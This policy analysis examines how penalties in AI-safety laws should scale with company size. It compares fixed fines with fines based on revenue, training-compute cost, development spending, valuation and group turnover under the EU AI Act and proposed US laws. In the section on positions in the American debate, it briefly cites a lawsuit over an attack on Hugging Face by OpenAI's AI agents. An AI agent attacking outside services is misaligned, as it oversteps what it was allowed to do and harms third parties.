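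Simplicity is a better argument for fixed fines, though a limited one. To apply a fixed fine, nobody has to decide which year's sales to use, how to convert currencies or whether to count the sales of Developer C's parent. Officials in California and Illinois still need some of the same information to decide whether the law applies, because both states use a $500 million revenue threshold that includes the sales of affiliated companies. But they only need to know whether a company is above the threshold, which will be obvious for most frontier developers.

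Fixed fines can also reflect the seriousness of the offence. The FRONTIER Act sets fines of $10,000 a day for failing to register, up to $1 million for hiding an incident and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order. Percentage fines can vary with the offence too, as they do under Article 99, although Article 101 has a single cap for every breach. Clearly tying a large fine to the offence may also help it survive a claim in an American court that it is excessive.

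Revenue growth is the hardest problem for fixed fines. If Developer A's revenue doubles in a year, its Article 101 cap doubles to $3.6 billion, while a $1 million fine falls from the equivalent of nine minutes of revenue to less than five. Federal law adjusts many civil penalties for inflation, but an increase of about 3% a year would offset little of that growth.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the coverage thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise them. Raising them would narrow the law to bigger companies, for which the same $1 million fine matters less. But Congress would have to pass another law to raise the fines by more than inflation, and the experience of California and New York suggests that legislators may face more pressure to cut a fine than to increase it.

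A percentage also takes the same share of revenue from every company, although, as the deterrence examples showed, equal shares don't always deter equally. Legislatures have options besides fixed fines and percentages of annual revenue. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used in training. A legislature can also index a daily charge to revenue. At 0.6% of average daily revenue, Developer A would owe about $1 million a day, and a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe about $8,000. The charge would keep pace with a company's growth, and the total would rise for as long as the violation lasted. It would need a minimum, though, since Developer B would owe only about $330 a day.

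### Positions in the American debate

Anthropic is the clearest supporter among the developers of indexing fines to revenue, which it proposed in June 2026. It had earlier backed SB 53, and the Assembly committee still listed it as a supporter after legislators cut the bill's maximum fine to $1 million. This is weak evidence that Anthropic changed its mind, because a company can support a bill without preferring its fines.

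OpenAI's position on revenue-indexed fines is not known. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports OpenAI's complaint that the California suit "appears to single out OpenAI". Setting fines as a percentage of revenue wouldn't address that complaint, which is about the choice of defendant.

Trade groups have mostly argued about parts of these laws other than the fines. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended. The Assembly committee described the lower fine as a response to opponents' concerns but didn't name the groups that had asked for it. In July, CCIA (2026) and the Software and Information Industry Association wrote against an earlier version of the Massachusetts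 proposal, objecting that no credible system existed for auditing AI companies. Their letter didn't mention the fines, and their views on fixed or indexed penalties are unknown. The industry criticism of the Obernolte–Trahan draft in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* concerned audits and the risk that sharing data would expose trade secrets.

An audit costs a company money every year, whereas a company pays a fine only if it breaks the law and loses in court. With fines capped at $1 million per violation, a large developer has good reason to focus its lobbying on the audits, so its silence about the fines is not evidence that it accepts them. A cap of 3% of global annual revenue might well shift some of that lobbying to the fines.

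Safety advocates haven't settled on a penalty either. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports, asked Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and continued freedom for states to go further. They wanted the standards to be "enforceable" but didn't propose a penalty amount or a way to calculate one.

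The sponsors of the federal bills evidently disagree about how large fines should be, since their ordinary daily penalties range from $100,000 to $2 million. The FRONTIER Act's section-by-section summary lists its penalties without explaining how the sponsors chose them. Senators were discussing a broader duty in September, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under that plan, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Violations of such a duty would be especially hard to count. A developer with weak security across ten models might have committed one violation or ten, and a fixed daily fine would be ten times larger if each model counted separately.

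## Developers whose revenue is a poor measure of their size

A maximum fine set as a percentage of last year's revenue can be almost nothing for a lab with billions of dollars to spend. If a company's sales are growing quickly, the maximum can be many times smaller than the same percentage of its current sales. A fine at the same percentage can also hurt one loss-making company far more than another with equal revenue.

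### Labs that spend heavily and sell little

Developer B's cap under Article 101 is the fixed alternative of €15 million, because 3% of its revenue is only $600,000. Even €15 million may be too low. Suppose that skipping tests lets Developer B announce a model a month early, which helps it raise money on terms worth an extra $50 million. If the chance of a fine is one in four, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter the company from skipping the tests. At the same odds, a €15 million fine deters only breaches that gain the company less than €3.75 million.

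The nearest real example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in June 2024. In July 2026 it had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon, according to 智东西's Chinese-language article *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). It had already raised $7 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia was reportedly about to invest another $5 billion. The deal would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). SSI may have sales soon, since Globes reported in late August that a first product might be close (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026).

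If SSI released a model in the EU, its maximum fine under Article 101 would be €15 million, about 0.2% of the $7 billion it had raised. For a product such as a chatbot, its maximum under Article 99 could be zero, because the cap for SMEs is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, and SSI has sold nothing. SSI's LinkedIn page listed 33 people in July, far below the 250-person limit for SMEs, although a large enough shareholding by Nvidia could add Nvidia's staff and sales to the count. The zero cap would probably last until the end of the year in which SSI first sold something, because the law uses the previous year's turnover. Daily payments would be zero for the same reason.

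Anthropic's framework has a similar gap. It covers developers with either high AI revenue or high AI spending, so Developer B qualifies through its spending alone. SSI might too, though it doesn't publish its accounts. But the framework would scale their penalties by revenue, with no mention of a minimum, so SSI would owe nothing, even if the rate were tripled for repeat violations.

The FRONTIER Act's fines don't depend on revenue, but some of its duties do. In the U.S. House text, a "large frontier developer" must have had more than $50 million in revenue *and* spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Only developers of that size must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. If Developer B had earned $20 million in each of the three years, it would qualify with $60 million. If its sales had instead grown from $5 million to $10 million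 and then $20 million, its $35 million total would be too low, despite its spending billions. SSI could spend $10 billion and still have no duty to publish a framework. Changing "and" to "or", as in Anthropic's scope rule, would cover developers that spend heavily but have little revenue.

### Fast growth and the preceding financial year

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Research firm Sacra gives more exact figures from the same securities filing, including $4.585 billion for all of 2025. It also estimates sales were running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. The table shows how much a 3% cap depends on which figure the law uses.

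| Revenue figure | Amount | 3% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Financial year 2025 | $4.6 billion | $138 million |
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | $1.06 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8 billion | $2.03 billion |
| Estimated annual rate in October 2026 | $80 billion | $2.4 billion |

Article 101 caps fines according to revenue in the preceding financial year. If the Commission had fined Anthropic in early December 2026, the cap would have been $138 million, about a fifteenth of the cap that its third-quarter rate of sales would have produced. Anthropic took in $138 million every 18 hours during that quarter. The daily payments for AI systems under Article 75c have the same weakness. Based on 2025 revenue, they could have been at most about $628,000 a day, while the company was taking in $184 million a day.

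The article doesn't define "preceding," but it almost certainly means before the decision rather than before the breach. The EU's Court of Justice reads similar wording in competition law that way, and the European Data Protection Board applies the same rule to privacy fines. The Court allowed an exception in *Britannia Alloys* (2007), where the company had sold its business and had no turnover in the year before the decision, by letting the Commission use an earlier year of normal trading. This exception wouldn't help against SSI, which has no earlier year of sales, and it probably wouldn't allow officials to use more recent figures just because a company is growing fast.

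The date of the decision can therefore matter more than the percentage, which gives a growing company a reason to settle quickly and officials who want a large fine a reason to wait. If Anthropic's sales in the fourth quarter of 2026 at least match those in the third, its revenue for the year will exceed $50 billion. Its cap would then rise from $138 million for a decision in December to at least $1.5 billion for one in January, assuming the Commission can use the 2026 figures by then.

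The lag weakens deterrence less than the December figure suggests, because the fine is based on revenue in the year before the decision, and EU investigations often take years. If Anthropic's executives had considered hiding a safety report in August 2026, they would have had to think about a fine in 2028 or later, based on sales that they presumably expected to be much higher. If the law used the year before the breach, they would have known that the fine couldn't exceed $138 million.

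The same rule favours a company in decline. If Developer A's revenue halves to $30 billion during an investigation, its cap falls from $1.8 billion to $900 million, even if it made most of its gain while sales were high. A legislature could avoid both problems by using revenue from the 12 months before the breach or the 12 months before the decision, whichever is higher. Officials could calculate a listed company's 12-month total from its published quarterly results without waiting for the financial year to end, but they would have to demand accounts from private companies.

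Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four would give a more current figure, but one that is easier to manipulate. A company that expected a fine could delay a large contract by a few weeks, and each $1 billion it moved out of the quarter would lower a cap of 3% of revenue by $120 million. With a 12-month total, the same delay would lower the cap by $30 million.

### Losses and the ability to pay

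*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. But it ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $138 million fine would have taken less than 1% of that. By the end of September 2026 it had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line, despite another operating loss that quarter. A $2 billion fine would have been 1.4% of the amount available.

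A company's cash and its ability to raise more are therefore better indicators of what it can pay than its losses are. Suppose two developers each have $60 billion in revenue and lose $5 billion a year, but one has $100 billion in cash and the other has $6 billion. A $1.8 billion fine equals about four months of losses for each. After paying it, the first has enough cash to cover more than 19 years of losses, while the second has ten months to find new investors, who may be reluctant to put in money that will partly go towards a fine.

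Long-term contracts make a fine harder to pay. In its filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An earlier draft of the filing put infrastructure spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic either couldn't cancel or would have to pay regardless of usage. A developer with contracts like these and little cash would have to find the money for a fine elsewhere, perhaps by cutting staff or research, including safety research. Paying in instalments would ease that pressure without reducing the total.

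None of this is a strong reason to lower the percentage for every company that loses money. Many AI developers choose to lose money because they expect faster growth to be worth more later, and an automatic discount would reward the ones that spend the most aggressively. It makes more sense to keep the cap and let a company prove it can't pay, as EU competition and privacy rules already do.

### Other bases compared

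Legislators could base penalties on something other than total revenue. To compare the options, suppose Developer A makes a profit of $20 billion, spends $15 billion a year on AI development, is worth $200 billion and has raised $90 billion from investors. The computing power for its latest model cost $1 billion. Developer B spends $3 billion a year, all of it on AI development, is worth $30 billion and has raised $10 billion. The computing power for its latest model cost $500 million.

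Every rate in the table except the one for training compute would make Developer A's maximum penalty $1.8 billion, the same as under Article 101. For training compute, the table uses the rate that California legislators chose for a first violation.

| Basis | Rate | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total annual revenue | 3% | $1.8 billion | $600,000 |
| AI-derived revenue | 3% | $1.8 billion | $600,000 |
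| Cost of training compute | 10% | $100 million | $50 million |
| Development spending over 36 months | 4% | $1.8 billion | $360 million |
| Annual profit | 9% | $1.8 billion | $0 |
| Company value | 0.9% | $1.8 billion | $270 million |
| Capital raised | 2% | $1.8 billion | $200 million |

In the earlier example, a penalty must exceed $200 million to deter Developer B. Of these bases, only development spending and company value produce a large enough penalty at these rates, though capital raised falls just short.

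### SB 1047 and the cost of training compute

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, is the best-known attempt to base AI penalties on something other than revenue. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The 30% maximum would have been $300 million for Developer A and $150 million for Developer B.

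SB 1047 generally covered new models only if their training compute cost more than $100 million, so the penalty cap for such a model would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. New York's legislature put the same two amounts into the first version of the RAISE Act, perhaps with SB 1047 in mind.

These penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The official summary of an earlier draft, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, described a civil penalty for violations but mentioned no such condition. Developer A's model caused no known harm, so to penalize the developer over its withheld safety report, the attorney general would have had to prove that a weakness nobody had exploited was an imminent threat.

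Training cost measures Developer B's size much better than revenue does, because a lab needs a lot of computing power to train a frontier model, whether or not it has customers. The bill also made training cost harder to understate by using average market prices for cloud computing, so a developer that owned its chips couldn't claim that training had cost only the electricity. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to keep records for seven years on customers capable of training a covered model. The attorney general could have checked a developer's figures against these records, unless the developer owned its cluster.

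The developer would still have had a lot of influence over the number. The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that developers had to "reasonably" assess whether a model's cost passed the $100 million threshold. A developer facing a penalty could argue that failed training runs, early experiments and using other models to produce training data weren't part of training. If these made up half the computing power, excluding them would halve the penalty.

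More seriously, the penalty shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If a new method produces an equally dangerous model with a fifth of the computing power, the maximum penalty falls by four fifths. The maximum also stays the same however many people use the model, so it is a poor guide to the profit from releasing it early. For Developer A, the rate would have to be 180% to match the EU's $1.8 billion.

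### Development spending over three years

Total development spending captures more of what a lab does, including failed runs and staff. The FRONTIER Act uses it to decide which duties apply, not to set fines, but the Act's definition could serve both purposes. The definition covers money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it. A lab that buys $3 billion of chips therefore can't reduce the figure by spreading their cost over several years.

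Only the company has all the information, so an agency would need the power to inspect its accounts. The hardest part would be separating development from serving customers, because the same chips can do both. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $7.33 billion in 2025, and if half of that went to serving customers, only the other half should count. A company facing a fine would have an incentive to put as much as possible in the customer category. Deals like the one between SSI and Nvidia, under which SSI is due to receive access to large numbers of Nvidia's chips, raise another problem. If a lab pays for such access with shares, someone has to put a price on it.

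Counting spending on security and evaluation has the awkward effect of raising the cap for developers that spend more on safety. But the effect is small. At 4%, an extra $100 million spent on testing raises the cap by $4 million, and a regulator can still impose a lower fine on a company that tested carefully.

A 36-month total also responds slowly to changes in spending. This is useful if a lab cuts its budget before a decision, but the total understates the size of a lab that has just increased its spending tenfold. Since the FRONTIER Act recalculates the total every month, a legislature could keep the monthly update and shorten the period to a year.

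### AI-derived revenue and profit

Basing the penalty on AI-derived revenue would not change what the low-revenue lab or the other developer owes, because both sell only AI. It would affect only companies with other businesses, which have more room to manipulate the figure. If an office-software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 monthly subscription, it can attribute $10 of the price to AI, or $2. Auditors can check whether the company uses a consistent method, but there may be no correct way to divide the price.

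The size of a profit-based penalty depends heavily on how the law defines profit, as Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show. Nolan reports that the company had a net loss of $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on notes that could convert into shares. Its operating loss was only $567 million. Its adjusted profit, which excludes costs such as share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, was about $2.5 billion, a 15% margin. A 9% penalty for that quarter would be about $229 million on the adjusted figure and zero on either of the others. All three figures come from the company's own accounts, so it could argue for zero without falsifying anything.

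### Company value and capital raised

Company value has the advantage of reflecting what investors expect a company to earn in future. Developer B skips its tests to impress investors, so its value is a better guide to what it stands to gain than its current sales.

But a developer's valuation changes too quickly to be a dependable basis for a fine. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at $183 billion in December 2025 and $965 billion by June 2026. On the first day of trading in November, its shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A penalty of 0.9% of Anthropic's valuation would have been about $1.6 billion in December, $8.7 billion in June and more than $18 billion at the opening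 price. By the close that day, it would have fallen by over $2 billion.

A listed company's market value is public, but for a private company, officials would have to rely on its latest funding round, which may be a year old, or hire a valuer whose estimate the company would dispute. News of a serious breach may also lower a listed company's share price, and therefore the fine, so the law would need to use the value from before the news became public.

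Capital raised is steadier and easier to document, because share sales leave records even at private companies. Anthropic's November offering alone raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and a 2% penalty on that would be $1.6 billion. SSI would owe $140 million on its first $7 billion. However, a company could keep the total down by borrowing or leasing equipment instead of selling shares. Anthropic has about $161 billion in equipment leases linked to the chipmaker Broadcom, and a legislature would have to decide whether these count. An established company that funds its AI work from profits might also have raised almost nothing for decades.

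### Combining revenue with spending

No single alternative works for every developer, but a legislature doesn't have to choose only one. It could keep the percentage of revenue and replace the fixed alternative with a percentage of annual development spending:

cap = max(3% × annual revenue, 7% × annual development spending)

Developer A's cap stays at $1.8 billion, because 7% of its $15 billion in development spending is only $1.05 billion. Developer B's rises to $210 million, just enough to deter it in the earlier example. The cap is based on spending for any company whose development spending is more than about 43% of its revenue.

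This would also reduce the lag for fast-growing companies, which usually spend before they sell. If all of Anthropic's 2025 compute and infrastructure costs had counted as development spending, its cap in December 2026 would have been $513 million instead of $138 million. A fixed minimum would still be useful for small labs, and disputes over what counts as development would remain. But under Anthropic's framework, an agency would already need to measure a lab's development spending to decide whether the law covered the lab, so it could use the same figure to set the cap.

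## Which companies in a group are counted

Developer C has annual revenue of $2 billion and belongs to a group with annual revenue of $400 billion. A 3% penalty cap is $60 million if it is based only on the developer's revenue and $12 billion if it is based on the group's.

| EU penalty | Developer C's sales only | Whole group's sales |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 (3%) | $60 million | $12 billion |
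| AI Act, highest tier of Article 99 (7%) | $140 million | $28 billion |
| Digital Services Act (6%) | $120 million | $24 billion |
| Daily payments under Article 75c (5% of average daily turnover) | $274,000 a day | $55 million a day |

The best argument for counting the whole group's revenue is that the group may receive most of the gain from a breach. If Developer C's model goes into its parent's search engine and phones, the profit from an early release appears mainly in the parent's accounts. If the breach brings in $400 million in profit, as in the earlier examples, the $1.6 billion fine needed to deter it is 27 times the cap based on the lab's own sales but only 0.4% of the group's revenue. The argument is weaker if the group earns most of its money from groceries, because those sales are unrelated to the lab's gain.

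A $12 billion fine would also equal six years of Developer C's revenue, so only the parent could pay it. A law therefore has to specify which companies owe the fine as well as which companies' sales set the cap, and the two groups can differ.

### Undertakings and decisive influence

EU competition law imposes fines on undertakings. A parent and a subsidiary belong to the same undertaking if the parent exercises "decisive influence", meaning the subsidiary mostly follows the parent's instructions rather than deciding for itself how to act in the market. The parent can then owe the fine even if it took no part in the breach.

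In *Akzo Nobel* (C-97/08 P, 2009), a case about a cartel in an animal-feed additive, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission can presume a parent exercises decisive influence over a subsidiary if it owns all of the subsidiary's shares. This makes decisive influence much easier to prove. The parent can rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary acted independently, but ordinary signs of ownership, such as appointing directors and approving budgets, count against it. Developer C's parent would need evidence that the lab decides for itself what to release, when and at what price. Showing that it lets researchers choose their own experiments probably wouldn't be enough.

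When a parent company doesn't fully own a subsidiary, the Commission usually has to look at who holds the votes, appoints the board and can veto the business plan. Financial investors aren't exempt. In 2021 the Court of Justice upheld a decision that made the bank Goldman Sachs liable alongside the cable maker Prysmian, which one of the bank's funds had controlled during a cartel.

### The ILVA ruling on privacy fines

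The Court of Justice extended this approach to GDPR caps in *ILVA* (C-383/23), decided on 13 February 2025. Danish prosecutors accused ILVA, a Danish furniture chain in the Lars Larsen Group, of breaking the rules on how long a company may keep customers' data. The case involved 350,000 customers according to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, though McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the “undertaking”* puts the number at 35,000 or more.

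Prosecutors took the group's turnover into account and sought a fine of 1.5 million kroner. The lower court considered only ILVA's turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. The appeal court then asked the Court of Justice whose turnover counted.

Pingen (2025) explains in *ECJ* that a fine may reflect the worldwide turnover of the whole group. This holds even if the parent and the group's other companies were not responsible for the breach, according to Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice's Ruling on Parental Liability*. A national authority could therefore fine Developer C alone for a privacy breach and still apply a cap of 4% of $400 billion, or $16 billion.

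The group's size also affects fines below the cap. McCann FitzGerald notes that, for a fine to be effective and proportionate, authorities must consider the "actual or material economic capacity" of the company fined, including that of the undertaking it belongs to. Developer C therefore couldn't expect the same fine as an independent lab with identical sales, though authorities wouldn't have to multiply the fine by 200 because its group is 200 times larger.

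### Elon Musk's companies in the decision against X

In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act: €45 million for misleading "verified" checkmarks, €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertisements and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) shows how officials apply the idea of an economic unit to a group that includes an AI lab. Republicans on a U.S. House committee released the text in January 2026, and the Commission published it that May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

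In July 2024 the Commission took the position that X's provider was Musk and every company he controlled. It named the rocket company SpaceX, the tunnelling firm The Boring Company, the brain-implant maker Neuralink and the AI developer X.AI, and called them the "Musk Group". The list didn't include Tesla, in which Musk holds only a minority of the shares.

X objected that these companies worked in unrelated markets and that the Digital Services Act refers to "providers", which it said meant something different from "undertakings". It relied on *Sumal* (2021), in which the Court of Justice allowed victims of a cartel to sue a subsidiary for its parent's conduct, but only if the subsidiary's business was connected with the cartel. The Commission replied that this condition protects subsidiaries from being held liable for their parents' conduct. It argued that no such connection is necessary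 when a parent is held liable for its subsidiary's conduct.

The final decision held four parties jointly liable: X's Irish company, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings and Musk personally. X.AI Holdings owned all of X Holdings, which owned all of the Irish company through other subsidiaries, so the Commission could rely on the *Akzo Nobel* presumption. For Musk, it relied on evidence of control, such as the papers from his purchase of Twitter and his posts announcing changes to the checkmarks and free data access.

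SpaceX and Neuralink don't owe any of the fine, but their sales may have counted towards the cap. The Digital Services Act borrows its definition of turnover from EU merger law, which adds up the sales of companies under common control. Under that law, control means owning more than half the capital, holding more than half the votes, being able to appoint more than half the board, or having the right to manage the company. The European Commission based the cap on the turnover of the "single economic unit ultimately controlled by Mr. Elon Musk". It never listed the unit's members, but it treated the unit's turnover as separate from that of X.AI Holdings, so SpaceX was probably included.

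Nobody calculated that cap, because X supplied only the turnover of X Holdings. That was enough for the Commission to find that the three fines totalled less than 6% of X Holdings' 2024 turnover. The published text omits the figure, but the turnover must have been at least €2 billion. To impose a fine of several billion euros, the Commission would have needed figures for the other companies, and X's refusal to provide them would have been a serious obstacle.

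The wide cap also had little visible effect on the amount. The group's sales raised the maximum, but the Commission set the fine far below it. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected and reported that it wasn't based on the revenues of Musk's other businesses. Officials said the amount reflected the nature of the infringements, according to Eunews (2025).

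The more important effect may be on who has to pay. Fabbri (2026) argues in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that the Commission has made the Digital Services Act a matter of corporate governance as well as platform governance by extending liability up the ownership chain. The decision gives an executive who controls an AI lab a personal reason to care about the lab's compliance.

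X.AI Holdings challenged the decision in February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises its arguments, including that "provider" doesn't cover everyone linked by shareholdings and that the single-unit doctrine can't be applied under the Digital Services Act without a clear mandate from the legislature. A ruling in its favour would make it harder for the Commission to count a whole group's sales under Article 101 of the AI Act.

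### Whose turnover Article 101 means

The AI Act words its fines for AI systems and for models differently. Article 99, on AI systems, applies its percentages to an offender that is "an undertaking", so the reasoning in *ILVA* probably applies there too. In the European Commission's online text, Article 101, on models, lets the Commission fine "providers" up to 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" and doesn't mention undertakings.

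On the narrow reading, Developer C's cap is $60 million. The Act defines a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75*. A lab with its own legal identity meets that definition without its parent. The 2026 amendments strengthen this reading because Article 75(1), as published by EUR-Lex, now refers to "providers forming part of the same undertaking", which would make little sense if a provider were already the whole undertaking. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 101.

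The Commission's reasoning against X also supports the narrow reading, and Developer C's lawyers could quote it. The Commission interpreted "provider" broadly partly because the Digital Services Act doesn't define the term, whereas the AI Act does. It also relied on the Digital Services Act's definition of turnover, and the AI Act has no such definition. It acknowledged that EU laws sometimes use "provider" for a single legal entity and sometimes for an economic unit. It also insisted that a definition in one EU law doesn't control the meaning of the same word in another unless the second law refers to the first.

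On the wide reading, the cap is $12 billion. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and $60 million is unlikely to dissuade a group that earns that much in about 80 minutes. Even if the provider is a single company, its turnover could still be measured at group level. The GDPR defines the organisations it regulates in nearly the same words, as natural or legal persons or other bodies, and the Court of Justice still used the group's turnover in *ILVA*. However, the GDPR's fining article uses the word "undertaking", which its preamble links to competition law, whereas Article 101 doesn't use that word.

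For a group that supplies both a model and a chatbot, the narrow reading would have a result that legislators probably didn't intend. The group's sales count under Article 99, so the cap for misleading the AI Office about the chatbot would be 1% of $400 billion, or $4 billion. The cap for failing to assess whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon would be only $60 million.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* adopts the wide reading, describing the cap as 3% of the group's worldwide turnover. The Commission doesn't appear to have taken a public position on Article 101. According to Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), the Commission's October 2026 draft of procedural rules concerns AI systems and repeats the phrase "same undertaking" but names no company.

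The Court of Justice would probably favour the wide reading, because the narrow reading would let a group lower its cap by putting its lab in a small subsidiary. This is far from certain, because courts are cautious about enlarging a penalty beyond its wording. A fine of less than $60 million on Developer C would avoid the question, as the fine on X did. The first fine above that level would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit over which reading is right, so the legislature would do better to amend the article before then.

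### How the test applies to existing labs

Google DeepMind resembles Developer C, since Alphabet owns it outright and the *Akzo Nobel* presumption would apply, but the choice between the two readings may matter less for it. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Google sells access to the Gemini models under the Google brand, so Google itself is probably the provider, and its advertising sales would count even on the narrow reading. The choice matters most for a lab that releases models in its own name and has a much larger parent.

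In March 2025, xAI and X became sister companies under X.AI Holdings, and in February 2026 SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI. If SpaceX owns all of xAI, the Commission can presume that SpaceX has decisive influence over it and count SpaceX's sales of rockets and satellite internet when setting a fine over xAI's models. The Commission would then have little need for its original "Musk Group" theory, which required showing that Musk's businesses form a single unit.

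OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company with a minority stake. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove the board. Microsoft held about 27%. New investment since then has probably reduced both percentages. The foundation's power over the board would very likely make it part of the undertaking, but including it would barely affect the cap because it sells almost nothing. Microsoft's larger stake didn't come with the same power, so its hundreds of billions of dollars in annual sales probably wouldn't count.

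The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, in which Google and Amazon are both large investors. A shareholding without control doesn't raise the cap. An investor would come closer to decisive influence if it could veto the lab's budget or its choice of chief executive. Dependence on an investor's data centres is a harder case. A cloud company that can cut off a lab's computing power has leverage over it, but a supplier can have that leverage without owning any shares, and EU law doesn't normally treat a company and its suppliers as a single company.

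The test for small-company status is stricter. Under the EU's standard definition, a company generally has to count a proportionate share of the staff and sales of any shareholder that owns 25% or more of it. If Nvidia held 30% of SSI, SSI could stop qualifying for the SME rule that reduces its Article 99 cap to zero, even though Nvidia's sales wouldn't count towards the percentage-based cap. SSI's cap for a banned practice would then be the fixed €35 million.

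### Affiliates in American law

Full ownership of a subsidiary creates a presumption of decisive influence under EU competition law, but American law requires more than ownership and control to hold a parent liable. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution at a chemical plant, the Supreme Court held that the government had to show either that the parent itself ran the polluting facility or that it misused the subsidiary's separate legal form, for example to commit fraud.

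American legislators usually count a company's group by writing "affiliates" into the statute. The proposed Massachusetts amendment defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. A lab with $50 million in AI revenue would be covered if its affiliates had another $500 million in AI revenue, but a parent's revenue from other businesses, such as groceries, wouldn't count. The penalty clause doesn't mention affiliates, and its maximum is fixed regardless of the group's revenue.

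If Congress turned Anthropic's proposal into a cap of 3% of "the developer's global annual revenue", a court would probably count the revenue of Developer C and any subsidiaries it owned, but not its parent's, making the cap about $60 million. To raise the cap to $12 billion, Congress would have to expressly include affiliates' revenue. If it also wanted the parent to pay, it would have to make the parent liable.

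The definition of control matters just as much. A model federal statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), sets a low threshold. It treats one company as controlling another if it holds 25% of the voting interests, can appoint a majority of the governing body or otherwise has a controlling influence. This definition helps determine which developers are covered, because a lab would have to publish a safety framework if it and its affiliates under common control spend at least $1 billion on AI research and development over 36 months.

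A 25% threshold is reasonable for that purpose, because counting too many companies only means that another lab has to publish its framework, but it would be a poor basis for a fine. If a company with $300 billion in revenue bought 26% of the votes in Developer A, a cap of 3% of group revenue would rise from $1.8 billion to $10.8 billion, even though other shareholders could outvote the investor every time. Two competing labs that shared such an investor would also become affiliates of each other, so each lab's sales would raise the other's cap. A legislature could avoid this by keeping the 25% threshold for coverage but counting an affiliate's revenue toward a fine only where there is majority control or the power to appoint the board.

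### Sale, spin-off and restructuring before a decision

A long investigation gives a group time to sell the lab. Under competition law, whoever ran the business when the breach took place remains liable after a sale, so the Commission can fine a former parent that no longer owns the lab.

Selling a subsidiary can affect the cap. In *Kendrion* (2013), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission applies the cap separately to a parent and subsidiary that have separated before the decision. Suppose Developer C's parent sells it to investors who have no other businesses. At 3%, the cap is about $11.9 billion for the former parent and $60 million for Developer C. The combined maximum is almost the same as before the sale, as long as officials also fine the former parent.

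Suppose instead that officials can fine only the lab, and that they use the parent's turnover only to calculate the lab's cap, as in *ILVA*. Selling the lab before the decision would then probably cut the maximum fine from $12 billion to $60 million. Whether the Commission can fine a former parent under Article 101 again depends on what "provider" means. If it means only the company that released the model, a parent that sells the lab before the decision would avoid the fine entirely.

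A partial spin-off wouldn't lower the cap if the group kept control. If the group listed Developer C on a stock exchange but kept 40% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the board, the two would almost certainly remain one undertaking. Few groups would give up a valuable lab just to lower the cap, but one that already planned to sell might well sell sooner.

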